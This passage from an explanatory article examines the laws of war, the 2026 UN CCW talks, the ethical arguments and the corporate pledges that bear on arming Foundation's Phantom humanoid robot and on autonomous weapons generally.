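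Sari illustrates this with Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for radar signals. Engineers store the signatures of enemy air-defence radars beforehand, and Harpy dives at a radar that matches a stored signature. Harpy breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

A person in a building has no such signature. A man with a rifle could be a soldier, a police officer or a frightened resident, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. The Phantom would have to tell them apart by their clothing, movement and surroundings, sometimes in the dark.

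The lawyers disagree about who may make these judgements. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Users of an autonomous weapon would therefore have to be confident, before switching it on, that every attack it might make would be lawful, so the ICRC wants strict limits on its targets, area and length of operation.

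Sari replies that nobody can verify a specific target before the machine has found it. If the law reserved every legal judgement for humans, all autonomous weapons would be illegal, which even the ICRC does not conclude. He argues that a machine may do part of the checking if people can predict how it will perform and account for the result.

He sees three options when a weapon's use requires such a judgement: return control to a person, let the machine judge, or break off the attack. A Phantom whose link is jammed cannot return control, and Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. An armed Phantom that is out of contact near civilians should therefore hold its fire. It would be much less useful in a fight, but it could still walk out or finish mapping the area.

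### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. It limits or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate agreements called protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The expert group finished three years of work early on September 5, 2026. Its report contains a definition, affirms that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law, and restricts weapons that can't comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethics, design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

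The last four words would have mattered greatly for a robot like the Phantom. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) linked them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. A neural network that learns from examples is hard to explain and can fail unexpectedly in a new place, so requiring predictability could have kept many such systems from choosing targets.

By then, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, making up 55% of its members. During the review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

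Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the account is detailed:

1. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol".
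2. Supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.
4. By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after that, and Russia or the United States could still block a binding version.

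Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms, but most governments taking part argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

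Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks on AI killer robots a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

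General humanitarian law and the buyer's own rules would govern a Phantom delivered in 2027, but no treaty specific to autonomous weapons would.

### Arguments over armed robots

Pathak mainly argues that robots would keep soldiers from being killed, especially in buildings, where defenders can wait behind a door. But an unarmed robot would also protect the first soldier through the door by finding the defender. The case for giving the robot a rifle depends on the fight that follows.

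He also argues that robots on the ground could be more precise than autonomous air strikes, which Open Magazine summarises as less collateral damage. A robot with a rifle would probably kill fewer residents than bombing their building would. But if the army would otherwise send soldiers, the robot would have to recognise civilians better than they do to reduce civilian deaths, and no published test suggests that the Phantom can.

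A better argument for military robots is that they could show more restraint than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it has identified its target. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger, which robots don't feel. But waiting helps only if the robot can eventually tell who is a civilian.

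A calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose there are 100 people in a block of flats, five of them fighters, and the robot's software classifies each person correctly 95% of the time. On average, it marks 4.75 of the five fighters as targets, along with 5% of the 95 civilians, which is also 4.75 people, so half of the people it marks are civilians.

Human approval could catch many of these errors if the operator understands the situation and has enough time, but it is not a guarantee. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing both men in the aircraft. An operator who has two seconds to review each of a robot's suggestions may approve them with little scrutiny.

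Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that autonomous weapons lower the barrier to war, according to Humanoid Guide. In a joint appeal in August, the UN and the ICRC also warned against weapons that make war easier to wage. Pathak's claim that fewer soldiers would die can be used to support this objection, because a government that expects to lose few soldiers may be quicker to attack. One reply is that armour and drones also protect soldiers, and few people want to ban those. The objection is also weaker for Ukraine, which is defending itself in a war it did not choose.

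Van Rooijen also worries that if humanoids become common in shops and factories, civilians may not realise that one walking towards them is armed. Clear markings could help, though an army may not want its robots to be easy to see.

Assigning responsibility is also a problem. If a Phantom lost its link and shot a civilian, the operator would not have chosen the target, the commander would have relied on the test results, and Foundation's engineers would not have intended the shot. A war-crimes court might convict none of them, because it usually requires proof of intent or something close to it. According to ThePrint, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, has described the view that new rules must close this gap because the law binds states and people, not machines.

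Sari argues that the duties stay with the people who deploy the weapon, whatever they delegate to it. The state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Both kinds of responsibility are easier to establish when investigators can reconstruct what happened, so a buyer could require the robot to record its camera footage, the software's output and who approved each shot.

Some opponents would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said that some decisions "must forever remain with the human being", above all whether to take a life, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Foundation's general policy is compatible with this principle, but Pathak's exceptions conflict with it. In July he said he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones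 and ground vehicles, according to Politis. This is a fair point about the robot's shape, since a drone that selects its own targets raises the same questions.

Finally, Pathak argues that Western companies should not leave this field to China. China's research may be a good reason for the US to study military humanoids and how to stop them, but it doesn't settle whether an American robot should fire without a person's approval.

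### What other companies allow

In an October 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible. NewsNation describes Foundation as breaking ranks with the companies that made such pledges.

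The letter doesn't rule out military customers, so a signatory can sell an army a robot that carries supplies or inspects a bomb. Figure goes further and refuses all defence work, according to Sacra's *Foundation*, so it would turn down even the unarmed logistics jobs that Foundation wants.

| Company | Military customers | Armed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Refuses | Refuses |
| Boston Dynamics and the other signatories | May accept | Refuse |
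| Foundation | Seeks | May build, with a human making the final decision |

Pathak thinks it is dangerous that more companies aren't following Foundation into military robotics. Their refusal leaves the US military with fewer suppliers, but they have commercial as well as ethical reasons for it. A warehouse or hospital may not want a robot that people have seen on the news firing a gun.

A company's pledge restrains the company much more than it restrains the buyer. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. Anyone who buys a robot through a dealer can bolt a gun to it, and a humanoid with good enough hands could simply hold the gun.

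AMD is in a different position because it sells parts. It offers defence-grade versions of some of its FPGAs, so it accepts military customers. No condition keeping the processors out of an armed Phantom appears in accounts of the Foundation deal. AMD could write one into the contract because it is working directly with Foundation, whereas a chipmaker can rarely track a processor after selling it through a distributor.
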